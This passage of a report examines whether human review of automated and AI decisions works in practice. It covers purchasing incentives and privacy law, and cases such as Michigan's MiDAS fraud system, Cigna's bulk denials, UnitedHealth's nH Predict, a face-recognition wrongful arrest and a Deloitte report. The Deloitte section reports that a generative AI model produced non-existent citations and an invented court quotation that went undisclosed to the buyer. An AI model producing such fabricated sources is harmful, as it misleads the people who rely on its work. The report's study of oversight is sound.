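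Michael Power, a scholar of accounting, described audits as "rituals of verification" in *The Audit Society* (1997). Auditors often cannot inspect the quality of work directly, so they inspect the organisation's own system for controlling quality. The organisation then arranges its work to produce the records that auditors want. If AI purchasing follows this pattern, reviewers will produce more sign-offs and written reasons, and will have less time for the cases themselves. A reviewer who has 54 seconds per case and spends ten of them writing a note for the file loses almost a fifth of the review time.

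Neither Edelman nor Power developed these theories by studying AI purchases. The theories are also hard to refute, because a critic can dismiss almost any policy or record as symbolic. However, a seeded-error test can settle whether a particular vendor's policies and records are symbolic.

Reviewers may also be useful to a vendor because, as Green argued, they can take the blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares them to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In a moral crumple zone, people blame a human operator who had little control over an automated system. This protects the system's reputation and the organisations behind the system, and it can happen by accident or by design.

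One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank. This misled them, and they shut off pumps that were still supplying water. Two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident "primarily on human error" in a front-page headline. Elish acknowledges that the operators made mistakes, but other people had designed the control room and put off repairs.

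Elish's theory predicts that AI purchasing contracts will make reviewers responsible for errors they lack the time or information to prevent. If claim 0418 became a scandal, the claims company could name the reviewer who signed it off. However, Elish's evidence comes from accidents and news coverage, and does not show that any organisation bought human review to have someone to blame.

### When effective review pays

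A vendor with nominal review saves money but risks getting caught. If it cares only about money, it will provide effective review when:

*p* × *L* ≥ Δ*C*

Here *p* is the probability, over a year, that someone detects the poor review and holds the vendor responsible. *L* is what the vendor would then lose, including damages, penalties and future business. Δ*C* is the extra yearly cost of effective review, which is $1.44 million in the two bids. If the vendor would lose $5 million, *p* must be at least 1.44 ÷ 5, or 28.8 per cent.

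| Loss if caught | Minimum yearly probability of detection |
|---|---|
| $20 million | 7.2% |
| $5 million | 28.8% |
| $2 million | 72% |
| $1 million | No probability is high enough |

If the loss were $1 million, the vendor would save money even if it were caught every year. A buyer that accepts a low cap on the vendor's liability may therefore remove the financial reason for effective review, however often it inspects. The condition also helps connect the theories, because an audit that checks only signatures keeps *p* low and a reviewer who takes the blame reduces *L*.

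The real threshold is probably higher, because Bid B's effective review would still let through 12 errors a day, which could also lead to a loss. If Bid B had a 10 per cent chance of incurring the same $5 million loss, the chance of detection under Bid A would have to be at least 38.8 per cent.

The length of the contract matters too. A vendor that expects only one serious check, at renewal, will compare the loss from being caught with everything it has saved since signing. The state contracts that Kim and Kesari describe last seven years on average. Over that time the vendor would save about $10 million under Bid A, so a single loss of $5 million would not deter it even if detection were certain.

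Frequent tests are therefore more useful to a buyer than one large penalty. If Bid A's reviewers catch 30 per cent of errors, they will find about 15 of 50 planted ones, so a contract that required them to find 35 would almost certainly expose the problem within a month. With *p* close to 1, the vendor would need only slightly more than $1.44 million a year at stake.

### Laws that reward a token reviewer

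Some laws, such as New York City's hiring law, give organisations another reason to involve people, because doing so can put a system outside their scope. The organisation saves money if the reviewer costs less than complying with the law would. Article 22 of the GDPR can create the same incentive.

As it stood in 2023, Article 22 gave people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that significantly affects them. Organisations could make such decisions only if they were necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation can argue that a decision is not "solely" automated if a reviewer approves it. EU regulators expect the reviewer's involvement to be meaningful, but the article does not define how much is enough.

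A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA for the data behind her score. SCHUFA described its method in broad terms but refused to disclose how it weighted the data, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that its customers made the actual decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made that argument harder to use when it ruled on the case.

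In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused consumer loans in almost all cases where the applicant had a poor score. The CJEU was also concerned that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in the law. SCHUFA, the agency that calculated the score, would not have to explain it, and the bank could not, because it generally lacks the information.

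This reasoning relies on how lenders behave, so it is a better test than a job description. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a constitutional law website, the court treated the score as a decision because of a factual finding about the banks. If reviewers at the claims company nearly always followed the developer's recommendations, a claimant could argue that the recommendations were decisions.

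The SCHUFA test measures how much a score influences decisions, not how well people review it. Lenders may follow a score almost every time because it is accurate. The CJEU did not set a percentage of cases in which lenders must follow the score for the test to apply. Its concern about a gap in legal protection applies less clearly when one organisation both runs the AI and employs the reviewers, although such an organisation could still try to rely on a token reviewer.

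California's new rules define what a reviewer has to do. They apply to automated decisions from 1 January 2027, and their definitions are in section 7001 of the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026). A system is covered if a business uses its output to make a significant decision without human involvement. As the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) quotes the definition, human involvement requires the reviewer to:

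- know how to interpret and use the output;
- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information;
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

A California lender with three reviewers for 1,200 loan applications a day would struggle to show that they analysed all the relevant information in less than a minute per application. It would have a much better case with 27 reviewers. California's definition therefore makes it harder to avoid the rules through token review. But all three of its conditions concern the reviewer's knowledge, work and authority, so a business could meet them without knowing how many errors its reviewers catch.

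Businesses have good reason to want the "human involvement" exception. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), businesses without it generally have to notify people before using the system, explain the result on request, and offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. The law firm Ogletree presents the exception as a way to avoid "burdensome compliance activities". Littler, another law firm, tells employers that they can take a tool outside the rules entirely, but adds that adequate review may be impractical when AI ranks thousands of applicants for a few jobs.

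The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024) was broader than the final rules and also covered technology that substantially facilitates human decisions. The state's chamber of commerce argued that the agency was exceeding its powers, and that the opt-out should apply only to significant decisions made without human involvement (CalChamber, 2025). In May 2025 the agency narrowed the definition after widespread criticism. The final version spares a business from issuing notices for every minor tool, but it also makes having a human reviewer more valuable.

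Colorado's law, which takes effect on the same day, has less of this weakness. Zweifel-Keegan explains that it covers a system whose output "materially influences" a decision, meaning the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. The law still covers a system when a human reviewer relies on its output. Colorado's law also covers decisions about public benefits, which California's does not.

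### How US cities buy AI

Research on real purchases supports some of these predictions, although it provides little evidence about reviewers. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 19 employees in seven US cities, conducted between December 2023 and June 2024. Five of the seven cities could not develop AI themselves. The researchers recruited participants through personal contacts, and most of the cities were large, so small towns may well have different problems.

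Much of the AI these employees described never went through a tender. Staff could often buy cheap tools with a city purchasing card, sign up for free services or accept donations without involving the procurement department. Palantir, for example, gave New Orleans its predictive policing technology as a "philanthropic gift". Cities also joined contracts that other governments had negotiated, often without adding terms of their own.

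A procurement director told the researchers that spending thresholds exist to "triage risk". They work reasonably well for office furniture, but the price of an AI tool is a poor guide to the harm it can do. A caseworker could use a cheap chatbot subscription to help decide whether a family needs investigating. The city accepts the vendor's standard terms for such a purchase and doesn't require the vendor to answer a questionnaire. These purchases may not involve even nominal oversight.

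Johnson and colleagues conclude from interviews that cities acquire most of their AI outside formal tenders, but they did not count purchases, so the share is unknown. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), which examines vendor-controlled early warning systems, also describes low-cost purchases, subscriptions and donations that avoid review. It cites earlier research for this, so it does not independently confirm their conclusion.

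Some cities review AI products even when they are acquired without a formal tender. One sends donated products through a central review, and three of the seven cities had set up a separate AI review. Such a review works only if staff know they must request it and reviewers can reject a purchase. In one city with a mandatory review, a vendor refused to disclose basic information about its model's performance because it was "proprietary", and the city did not buy the product. In other cities, reviewers could not block purchases, which went ahead even when vendors fell short of the city's standards.

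In formal purchases, vendors often refused to provide accuracy figures for different demographic groups or to change their contract terms. Cities usually had to sign a contract before they could try a system behind a vendor's paywall. In one chatbot purchase, the risk of inaccurate answers was "not part of the conversation". When vendors did provide figures, staff did not always know how to interpret them. One employee asked how anyone could tell whether a reported R-squared value, a measure of how well a model fits its data, was good.

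The interviews also show that a purchase can leave neither the city nor the vendor clearly responsible for testing. One city had bought a gunshot detection system, but the vendor neither shared evaluations nor explained how to evaluate the system, so staff developed their own measures. Seven of the 19 participants thought the vendor should handle monitoring and audits. That would reduce the city's work, but it would put the party with the most to lose from a bad result in charge of measurement.

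The study supports the idea that buyers struggle to judge quality, and shows that some do not try to. It did not compare cities' purchasing methods with the number of errors their reviewers caught, and it does not show that purchasing incentives caused any particular reviewer to miss an error.

### Evidence that buyers can improve oversight

Purchasing rules sometimes improve what vendors provide. City employees told Johnson and colleagues about purchases in which they negotiated safeguards or rejected a vendor. One supplier of autonomous drones was open about the technology's limits, and the city changed its policy to avoid using the drones where they were inaccurate. Another city stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker. Some employees also used risk assessments to ask vendors for specific design changes.

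The condition *p* × *L* ≥ Δ*C* suggests why product changes are easier to obtain than better review. A vendor can develop a log or a link to source documents once and spread the cost over all its customers, and the buyer can check within minutes that the feature works. The added cost of complying (Δ*C*) is low and the chance of being caught if the vendor doesn't comply (*p*) is high, so even a modest loss (*L*) gives the vendor enough reason to comply. Reviewers, however, are a recurring cost for each customer, and their mistakes are hard to see. Capability requirements are therefore likely to change products more often than process requirements change how carefully people work.

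Better products still matter. A link to the medical certificate would save the claims reviewers time, so fewer people could do the same work and Δ*C* would fall. Abbasi and colleagues suggest asking bidders for prototypes or a plan of how people will interact with the system. If bidders had to state the number of reviewers and the time per case in that plan, the agency could tell Bid A from Bid B before it awarded points.

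Records can help outsiders challenge a decision, as well as helping a company trace its own errors. The SCHUFA judgment gave people in OQ's position a stronger claim to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in their scores. Kim and Kesari report that Arkansas could not explain the details of a model it used to determine Medicaid benefits, and that an Idaho agency refused to disclose its benefits formula because it considered the formula a vendor's trade secret. A contract that requires records and lets the agency disclose them makes errors more likely to come to light, even if nobody reads the records at the time. This partly answers Edelman and Power, because a document written for show can later become evidence against the organisation that wrote it.

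Some vendors risk losing more than a single contract if their reputation suffers. Kim and Kesari note that companies such as Deloitte and Accenture sell to governments repeatedly. In a set of 621 state AI contracts, the ten largest vendors held contracts potentially worth more than $715 million. A scandal could cost a company of that size far more than the $5 million in the example, in which case Bid B would make financial sense even if the chance of detection were low. One vendor told Kuehnert and colleagues that in state and local government, "the more you share", the better your opportunities.

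But reputation can reward good review only if other buyers hear about it. The researchers suggest that the GovAI Coalition help governments share their experiences of vendors. The coalition has members in 900 agencies, according to Kim and Kesari, so it could reach many of a vendor's potential customers. The most useful information to share would be the results of reviewer tests, which few buyers seem to have.

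Without that information, buyers may rely on a company's size and name. Kim and Kesari argue that governments often respond to a failed AI project by signing longer contracts with established vendors. After its unemployment agency's fraud-detection system wrongly accused tens of thousands of people, Michigan replaced the original vendor with Deloitte under a ten-year contract projected to cost about $78 million. Like the original contract, the new one contained no meaningful terms for independent audits of the system's performance.

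## Failures where a human review step was in place

Some of the best-known failures of automated decision-making happened in organisations that had people to check the system's output. Court records, official reviews and news investigations describe what the reviewers had to do, how they worked and what went wrong. The systems range from a list of fixed rules to a language model.

### Unemployment fraud in Michigan

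The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), a fraud-detection system that the state later replaced, went live in October 2013. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions* calls it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". When the wages an employer reported did not match what an unemployment benefits claimant had declared, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. It then applied "logic trees", fixed rules that the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency had written.

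If a claimant did not reply within 10 days online or 14 days on paper, the rules required a finding of deliberate fraud. Some multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even when the claimant indicated that the mistake was honest. MiDAS had no way to establish a claimant's intent.

Michigan had hired a consultancy, CSG Government Solutions, to advise on fraud detection and manage the project, and a software company, FAST Enterprises, to configure the system. CSG recommended that MiDAS only suggest a decision, which an examiner would then review. Examiners would need a manager's approval only if they disagreed with the system, so even this proposed review would have made a fraud finding easier to confirm than to reject. CSG also wanted to change a culture in which "staff is reluctant to render a fraud determination" because they thought it too harsh.

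The agency also let MiDAS make many fraud findings by itself, usually at night. In other cases staff made the findings, but using the same logic trees. An examiner opened a case against Patti Jo Cahoo in May 2014, ten months after her benefits had ended, and MiDAS posted a questionnaire in her online account. She did not answer it, and later admitted that she had neglected to read the agency's letters there. A year later the agency demanded $34,475, of which $28,380 was a penalty. The agency's witness testified that examiners had taken part, but the fraud finding was still based on her failure to answer the questionnaire.

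The agency could not always tell whether a person had been involved. Its witness in another claimant's case said an examiner had made the findings, but the system's log had the word "batch", which marked an automatic step, beside each of them. The changes had also happened within seconds of one another, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

#### Error rates with and without an investigator

Michigan's unemployment agency eventually reviewed every case from October 2013 to August 2015 in which someone received a fraud penalty and did not appeal. It published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

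| How the agency reached the fraud finding | Cases | Share reversed | Approximate number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| By computer | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Flagged by computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

A reversal did not always mean that the person was entitled to the money. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they should not have but had not intended to commit fraud. An often-quoted error rate of 93 per cent comes from an earlier review, reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), that covered only some of the cases. The final review is more complete, though the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) still used the earlier figure in an explainer.

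The 44 per cent is the share of wrong findings among those that investigators let through. If an investigator recognised a false accusation and dropped it, there was no penalty, so the case never entered the review. The figures therefore do not establish that investigators halved the error rate.

A 44 per cent error rate among the penalties investigators confirmed could mean that they caught most of MiDAS's wrong accusations or none of them. Suppose MiDAS referred 1,000 cases to investigators and 850 of the accusations were wrong, the same share as in the computer-decided group. If investigators confirmed all 150 correct accusations and 118 of the wrong ones, 44 per cent of the penalties would be wrong (118 out of 268), even though investigators had caught 732 of the 850 errors, or 86 per cent. But if only 440 of the 1,000 accusations were wrong, investigators could have confirmed every accusation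 and the error rate would still be 44 per cent. A seeded-error test could have shown which was closer to the truth.

By May 2017 the agency had reviewed 14,454 of the cases in which staff had some involvement, and reversed 6,872 of them. In 72 per cent of those reversals, the original finding came from averaging a person's wages over a whole quarter, according to the agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

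Averaging earnings over a quarter can make an honest claimant appear to have hidden income. Someone might earn $1,300 a week for the first four weeks of a quarter, lose the job, and claim benefits for the other nine. The employer reports $5,200 for the quarter, which averages $400 a week over 13 weeks, so the claimant appears to have hidden $400 in each week of benefits. CSG had recommended spreading earnings this way when the employer did not respond and the claimant gave no credible figures. An investigator who followed this practice would have made the same mistake as the computer, however much time she had. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice.

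In another 15 per cent of the reversals, staff contacted the claimant and obtained information the agency had not had before, so a phone call might have been enough to refute some of those accusations.

#### How the agency responded

Staff told the agency's director, Sharon Moffet-Massey, that the system was finding fraud too often, and she had the automatic decisions switched off around August 2015. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* also describes earlier objections from Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who directed the agency's policy unit. He testified that he had advised against the logic trees for fraud and that his advice "went unheeded".

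In September 2015 the Department of Labor warned the agency that an automated system is not allowed to make fraud determinations. Moffet-Massey replied that her staff had searched the regulations and found no such limit. The department formally found a violation two months later. After a critical state audit in early 2016, the agency told FOX 17 (2016) that it generally agreed with the findings and was already acting on most of the recommendations.

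After its reviews, the agency set out to refund more than $20.8 million. A class action ended in a $20 million settlement in 2024, after nearly nine years. Two of the agency's supervisors avoided personal liability in 2023, when appeal judges held in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (FindLaw) that the four remaining plaintiffs had not shown a breach of clearly established law. The judges did not decide whether the questionnaires and notices were constitutional, and claims against two of the contractors were still pending at the time.

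Michigan also passed a law prohibiting fraud findings based solely on discrepancies that a computer identifies. The law's reach, like that of Article 22 of the GDPR, depends heavily on the word "solely". If the averaging practice had continued, an investigator who applied it to each case might have complied with the new law and still accused the same people.

### Claim denials at Cigna

Insurance rules in many US states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Regulators told ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, that they expect the doctor to examine the patient's records, check the coverage policy and apply medical expertise. The health insurer Cigna built a system, PxDx, that compares the diagnosis on a claim with the tests and treatments the company accepts for that diagnosis. Its doctors could then reject mismatched claims in bulk.

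Company documents show that Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them* quotes a former Cigna doctor as saying, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time." The reviewers in the claims example had 54 seconds per case, 45 times as long as the Cigna average.

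Cigna's doctors signed decisions without opening the patients' files, but nobody has published how many of those decisions were wrong. PxDx may have applied Cigna's coverage rules correctly nearly every time. But a doctor who read the file could have noticed a good reason for an unusual test, which a comparison of codes would miss. Becker's reports that the process may save Cigna millions of dollars a year when members do not appeal.

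The news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum revealed the system in March 2023. Cigna said it uses the technology to verify the coding on standard, low-cost procedures and to pay physicians faster. Two members sued in California, alleging that Cigna had broken state rules requiring a "thorough, fair, and objective" review. Cigna called the lawsuit "highly questionable", according to The Hospitalist, a medical magazine.

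Cigna can reasonably argue that a doctor adds little to a routine check of billing codes. If that is right, Cigna could ask regulators to let it openly automate denials based on those checks, and it could make appeals easy. A doctor's signature suggests to the patient that someone with medical training has considered the case, which may discourage an appeal that would have succeeded.

Cigna also set time targets for reviews outside PxDx. In early 2022, its dashboards showed targets of four minutes for a prior authorisation, in which the insurer decides whether to cover a treatment in advance, and four and a half minutes for a hospital discharge decision. In a ProPublica article reposted by PNHP, a physicians' group, former medical director Debby Day recalled colleagues telling her that they could not do a good job in four minutes. At four minutes each, reviewing the 300,000 PxDx denials would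 have taken 20,000 hours, which gives some idea of how much Cigna saved.

### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

UnitedHealth faces a similar accusation, but it disputes the facts and no court has yet decided them. The company sells Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans that provide the benefits of Medicare, the US public health insurance scheme mainly for people aged 65 and over. It tells members in its contract documents that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" about their care.

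In November 2023, UnitedHealth members and the estates of deceased members sued the company, alleging that it used a program called nH Predict in place of physicians to cut off payment for stays in skilled nursing facilities. The program estimates, among other things, how long a patient will need to stay, based on what happened to similar patients. The plaintiffs say they had to pay up to $70,000 out of pocket for continuing care.

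The complaint also alleges that employees who departed from the program's projections were disciplined or dismissed, according to Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*. The allegation comes from an investigation by the news site STAT, which first reported on the program. If it is true, these employees had formal authority to depart from the projections but could not safely use it, much like the advisers in Poland's employment offices.

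UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) gives a different account. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth does the reviews. It employs about 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, and about 122 physicians called medical directors. A coordinator may approve care but not refuse it. Doubtful cases go to a medical director, who has had eight to twelve weeks of training and decides them using Medicare's criteria "without relying on nH Predict". Coordinators stopped using the program in prior authorisation reviews in May 2023.

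Even by UnitedHealth's account, nH Predict could influence the number of refusals. Coordinators use it to help set the date of a patient's next review, when they either extend the stay or refer the case to a medical director. An earlier review means an earlier chance of refusal. The program could therefore lead coordinators to refer more cases, even if medical directors judge each one independently. Testing only the medical directors would not reveal this effect.

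A US Senate investigation reported in October 2024 that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using the company naviHealth and the program nH Predict in 2019. The increase is a good reason to investigate, but UnitedHealth started using both at the same time, so the figure does not separate their effects. It also does not show how many of the additional denials were wrong.

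Another widely shared claim is that nH Predict has a 90 per cent error rate. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, responded to one such post by noting that the story dates from 2023. The figure in the complaint is the share of appealed denials that were overturned. Patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the error rate among all denials could be much lower.

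#### Where the lawsuit stands

In February 2025, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law overrides them (*Memorandum Opinion and Order*, 2025). The claims for breach of contract and breach of good faith survived because they depend on whether UnitedHealth kept a one-sentence promise in its contract about who makes decisions.

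The plaintiffs then requested internal documents, and in March 2026 the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) granted much of the request. UnitedHealth must hand over records of how its internal AI Review Board oversaw nH Predict and name the board's members. It must also produce documents on the program's design, including whether its makers meant it to replace physicians' decisions, and on the savings UnitedHealth expected in this kind of care. It must disclose performance evaluations, pay and discipline since November 2017 for coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations on such care. The court did not require UnitedHealth to produce the program's source code or data.

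These documents are more relevant to human oversight than the code would be, because they could show whether the company rewarded staff for following the program's estimates. Inspecting the software would not reveal this.

A trial is at least a year away. The *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for the case to proceed as a class action, and set a trial-ready date of around 6 December 2027. In September the court extended a deadline for expert evidence and told both sides to propose new dates for other steps, so the timetable may have moved (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026).

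### Face recognition and wrongful arrests

Police who search a photo database with face recognition are supposed to treat a match as a lead and look for other evidence. The match in Robert Williams's case came with a printed warning that it was only an investigative lead and not probable cause for arrest.

In 2018, someone stole watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. Face recognition software compared an image from the security video with a database and flagged Robert Williams's driving licence photo as a likely match. A detective put his picture in a photo line-up and showed it to a security contractor, who had watched the video but had not witnessed the theft in person. She picked Williams. A magistrate then issued a warrant, and police arrested him in January 2020 for a crime he had not committed.

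The detective, the contractor and the magistrate could each have stopped the arrest, but each relied partly on an earlier step. The ACLU, the civil liberties organisation that represented Williams, sets out in *Williams v. City of Detroit* the allegation that the detective misled the magistrate by leaving information out of the warrant application. If so, the magistrate could not have weighed the evidence properly, however carefully she read the application.

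The line-up looked like an independent check, but face recognition had already selected someone who resembled the thief. The following calculation uses invented numbers. Suppose that before the line-up there is a 50 per cent chance that the suspect is guilty, and that a witness picks a guilty suspect 70 per cent of the time. If the police found the suspect through, say, a fingerprint, a witness might pick an innocent one only 10 per cent of the time. After a positive identification, the probability of guilt is:

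0.5 × 0.7 ÷ (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 87.5 per cent

Now suppose that a face search found the suspect. An innocent suspect will probably look a lot like the thief, so the witness might pick him 50 per cent of the time:

0.5 × 0.7 ÷ (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 58 per cent

The witness is equally careful in both cases, but the second identification adds very little to the match. The detective would have learned more from evidence that does not depend on appearance, such as where Williams's phone was on the day of the theft.

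The mistake was obvious once someone compared Williams with the image from the video. He sued in April 2021, and in June 2024 Detroit agreed to pay him $300,000 and change its practices (Fortune, 2024). According to the local broadcaster WXYZ, Detroit police said that general policies on technology, identification and arrests had applied at the time, and that they introduced a specific policy on face recognition after the incident. The ACLU maintains that the city had no policy on face recognition when officers arrested Williams, and refers to several later false arrests in Detroit that also involved it.

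The settlement is more precise than the warning on the match. Police may not arrest someone solely because of a face recognition result or because a witness picked that person from a line-up held directly after the search. They also may not hold a line-up based only on a face recognition lead (Bloomberg Law, *Facial Recognition Use Limited by Detroit Cops Due to Settlement*, 2024). An officer therefore needs other evidence before asking a witness, which deals with the problem in the calculation.

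These are still process requirements, and an officer could try to meet them with weak additional evidence. But a supervisor can check whether a file contains evidence obtained independently of the search much more easily than whether a detective took the words "investigative lead only" seriously. The ACLU's *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation's Strongest Police Department Policy* describes the terms as the strictest of any US police department.

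### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In Australia the buyer itself received the faulty output, unlike in Michigan, Minnesota and Detroit, where the people affected were not party to the purchase. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid Deloitte about A$440,000 for an independent review of the system that automatically penalises welfare recipients who do not meet obligations such as looking for work. It published the report in July 2025.

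Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that a report Deloitte had written for a government department cited publications that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte's staff had evidently not checked these references properly before delivering the report, and the department had not caught the errors before publishing it, although a library search could have exposed many of them.

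A corrected version published in October 2025 disclosed that Deloitte had used a generative AI model, which the original had not mentioned. Deloitte confirmed that some footnotes and references were incorrect and agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. The department said the substance of the review and its recommendations had not changed.

A buyer of an independent review is paying partly for the evidence behind the recommendations, even though the recommendations here may well be sound. For a large consultancy, repaying one instalment is a small loss compared with the value of its future government work, so the publicity was probably the greater penalty.

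If Deloitte had disclosed its use of AI at the start, the department would have known where to look for errors. Australia's AI model clauses give buyers a way to ask for this, but disclosure alone would not have corrected any footnotes. The department could also have required Deloitte to supply a copy of every source or a link to it, which would have made checking much quicker for both.

### What caused the failures

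One way to sort these failures is by whether a competent reviewer with enough time, the relevant information and the freedom to disagree could have caught the error. If so, the organisation can improve its review. Otherwise, it has to change the system or the rules behind it.

| Case | What the reviewers lacked | What purchasing terms contributed |
|---|---|---|
| MiDAS cases with an investigator | Mostly a sound rule to apply; in some cases, information from the claimant | CSG's advice under contract supported wage averaging, but the agency set the policy |
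| PxDx | Time, and probably an incentive to take more of it | No evidence that they did; Cigna built the system itself |
| nH Predict | Authority and incentive, if the allegations are true | Unknown; the promise to members gave them grounds to sue |
| Williams's arrest | Independent information, and a clear rule on what to do with a match | No evidence that they did |
| Deloitte's report | Nothing that would have prevented a check of the references | A requirement to disclose AI and supply sources would have helped |

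Michigan is the only case where the averaging practice kept a reviewer who followed instructions from catching most of the documented errors. Even there, an investigator with the authority to depart from the practice could have asked the employer for weekly wages. The agency found on review that employers were often slow to provide them, so this would have taken many more staff hours.

At Cigna, it is hard to separate a lack of time from a lack of incentive. The company paid doctors to sign 50 denials in ten seconds. Bulk sign-off was how the system worked, not just the result of underestimating how long a review takes, and longer time targets would have removed most of the saving. In the condition *p* × *L* ≥ Δ*C*, Cigna's extra cost of proper review (Δ*C*) was very high, and patients who received denial letters could not see how long the doctor had spent on their case.

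Michigan's purchase is the clearest case of contract terms directing people towards the wrong goal. CSG's contract called for reports on measures "critical for on-time delivery", and an agency manager said the company mainly kept the project on schedule, on budget and in line with the functions the agency had requested. A project can meet all three aims and still lead to thousands of false accusations. FAST contracted to configure almost all of the system and to ensure that its letters met legal requirements for delivery, but agency witnesses testified that the contractors did not write the questionnaires or notices.

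The agency controlled the logic trees, rejected CSG's advice to have an examiner review each decision, and left out wording that would have warned claimants what would happen if they didn't respond, so the contracts were not the main cause. A better contract could have required a trial on old cases with known outcomes, which would probably have exposed the averaging error before anyone received a bill, though an agency determined to find more fraud might not have asked for such a trial.

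The missing safeguard in face recognition was a rule for detectives, which a police force can adopt without changing its software contract. A supplier could help by refusing to sell to forces that have no such rule, but there is no sign in the accounts of Williams's arrest that the terms of sale played a part. The UnitedHealth documents may show more about purchasing, because naviHealth worked for the insurer as an outside company from July 2019 until a UnitedHealth subsidiary bought it in May 2020. If naviHealth's fees depended on shorter stays, the contract would have given it a reason to refuse care, but no such term is public.

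All of these cases came to attention because they went wrong, so a buyer cannot use them to estimate how often human review fails. A reviewer who corrects a certificate does not make the news. The cases also overrepresent errors that victims notice and can contest, such as the false accusation that Williams had stolen a watch. A claimant who receives slightly too little each month may never find out.

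The same limit applies to purchasing terms. Suppose all five organisations had vague requirements for human review, and so did 90 per cent of comparable organisations without a scandal. Even if the wording made no difference, there would be about a 59 per cent chance (0.9⁵) that all five had vague requirements. To find out whether the wording matters, a researcher would need to compare similar purchases with vague and specific terms, including those that never made the news, and test the reviewers in each.

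## Writing oversight requirements that can be tested

A buyer who writes "the system shall allow human oversight" into a contract can check only that people can intervene. The Council on Criminal Justice's suggested terms on overrides have much the same limitation. To check how well people review, the buyer has to decide which errors matter most and what share of them reviewers must catch.

### A clause with numbers in it

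Suppose that 300 of the 1,200 daily recommendations in the claims example would reduce, stop or refuse a benefit. Errors in these cases harm claimants most, so the agency could require a full eight-minute check of each one and of only a sample of the rest. A reviewer who spends six hours a day on cases can check 45, so eight reviewers could check 360: the 300 adverse recommendations, 50 randomly chosen payments and ten test cases. These figures are invented.

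| Subject | What the contract requires | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Workload | A trained reviewer checks every adverse recommendation and 50 random payments a day. No reviewer handles more than 45 cases a day. | Claims company |
| Information | The reviewer's screen shows the claim, the recommendation and a link to every document on file, including those the AI did not use. | Claims company, with the developer's help |
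| Authority to stop | Any reviewer may hold a decision, and a named manager may halt the AI, without penalty. | Claims company; the agency keeps a manual process ready |
| Logs | The agency can see each recommendation, the model version, the documents the reviewer opened, the time spent and the decision sent out. | Claims company |
| Catch rate | Reviewers catch at least 80 per cent of planted errors and wrongly change no more than 10 per cent of correct test cases. | The agency runs the test; the company must meet the rates |
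| Consequences | After a failed test, the company rechecks that month's adverse decisions at its own expense. After a second failure within six months, the agency withholds $50,000 a month until the company passes, and may end the contract. | Agency |

The eight minutes should come from a trial. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) suggests taking reviewers through the process several times to see how long a decision usually takes, using synthetic data if necessary. A daily limit may not be enough. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for aviation security, cites a study in which airport screeners' performance fell after ten minutes when their workload was high.

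The log has to record both the decision the reviewer approved and the decision that was sent out. GovInsider's *If your AI risk register says ‘human review', send it back* points out that a good review gives no protection if a different version leaves the organisation afterwards.

Authority to stop the system is of little use if stopping it also stops every payment. The ICO's *Human review* suggests arranging a fallback and agreeing how long it will be used while developers fix the problem. The agency should test the fallback by running it for a day before having to rely on it.

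If the agency's own staff did the reviewing, the agency would be responsible for their workload, their authority and the share of errors they catch. The vendor would still have to supply the screen and the logs, give notice of model changes and help insert test cases. The vendor should pay for missed errors only if its software hid the evidence. The agency could check this by giving some reviewers the complete paper file. If they catch the errors that their colleagues miss on screen, the screen probably hid the evidence.

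The penalty also has to exceed what the company could save by ignoring the clause. With three reviewers instead of eight, it would save about $25,000 a month, half the amount withheld after a second failure.

### Planted threats at airports

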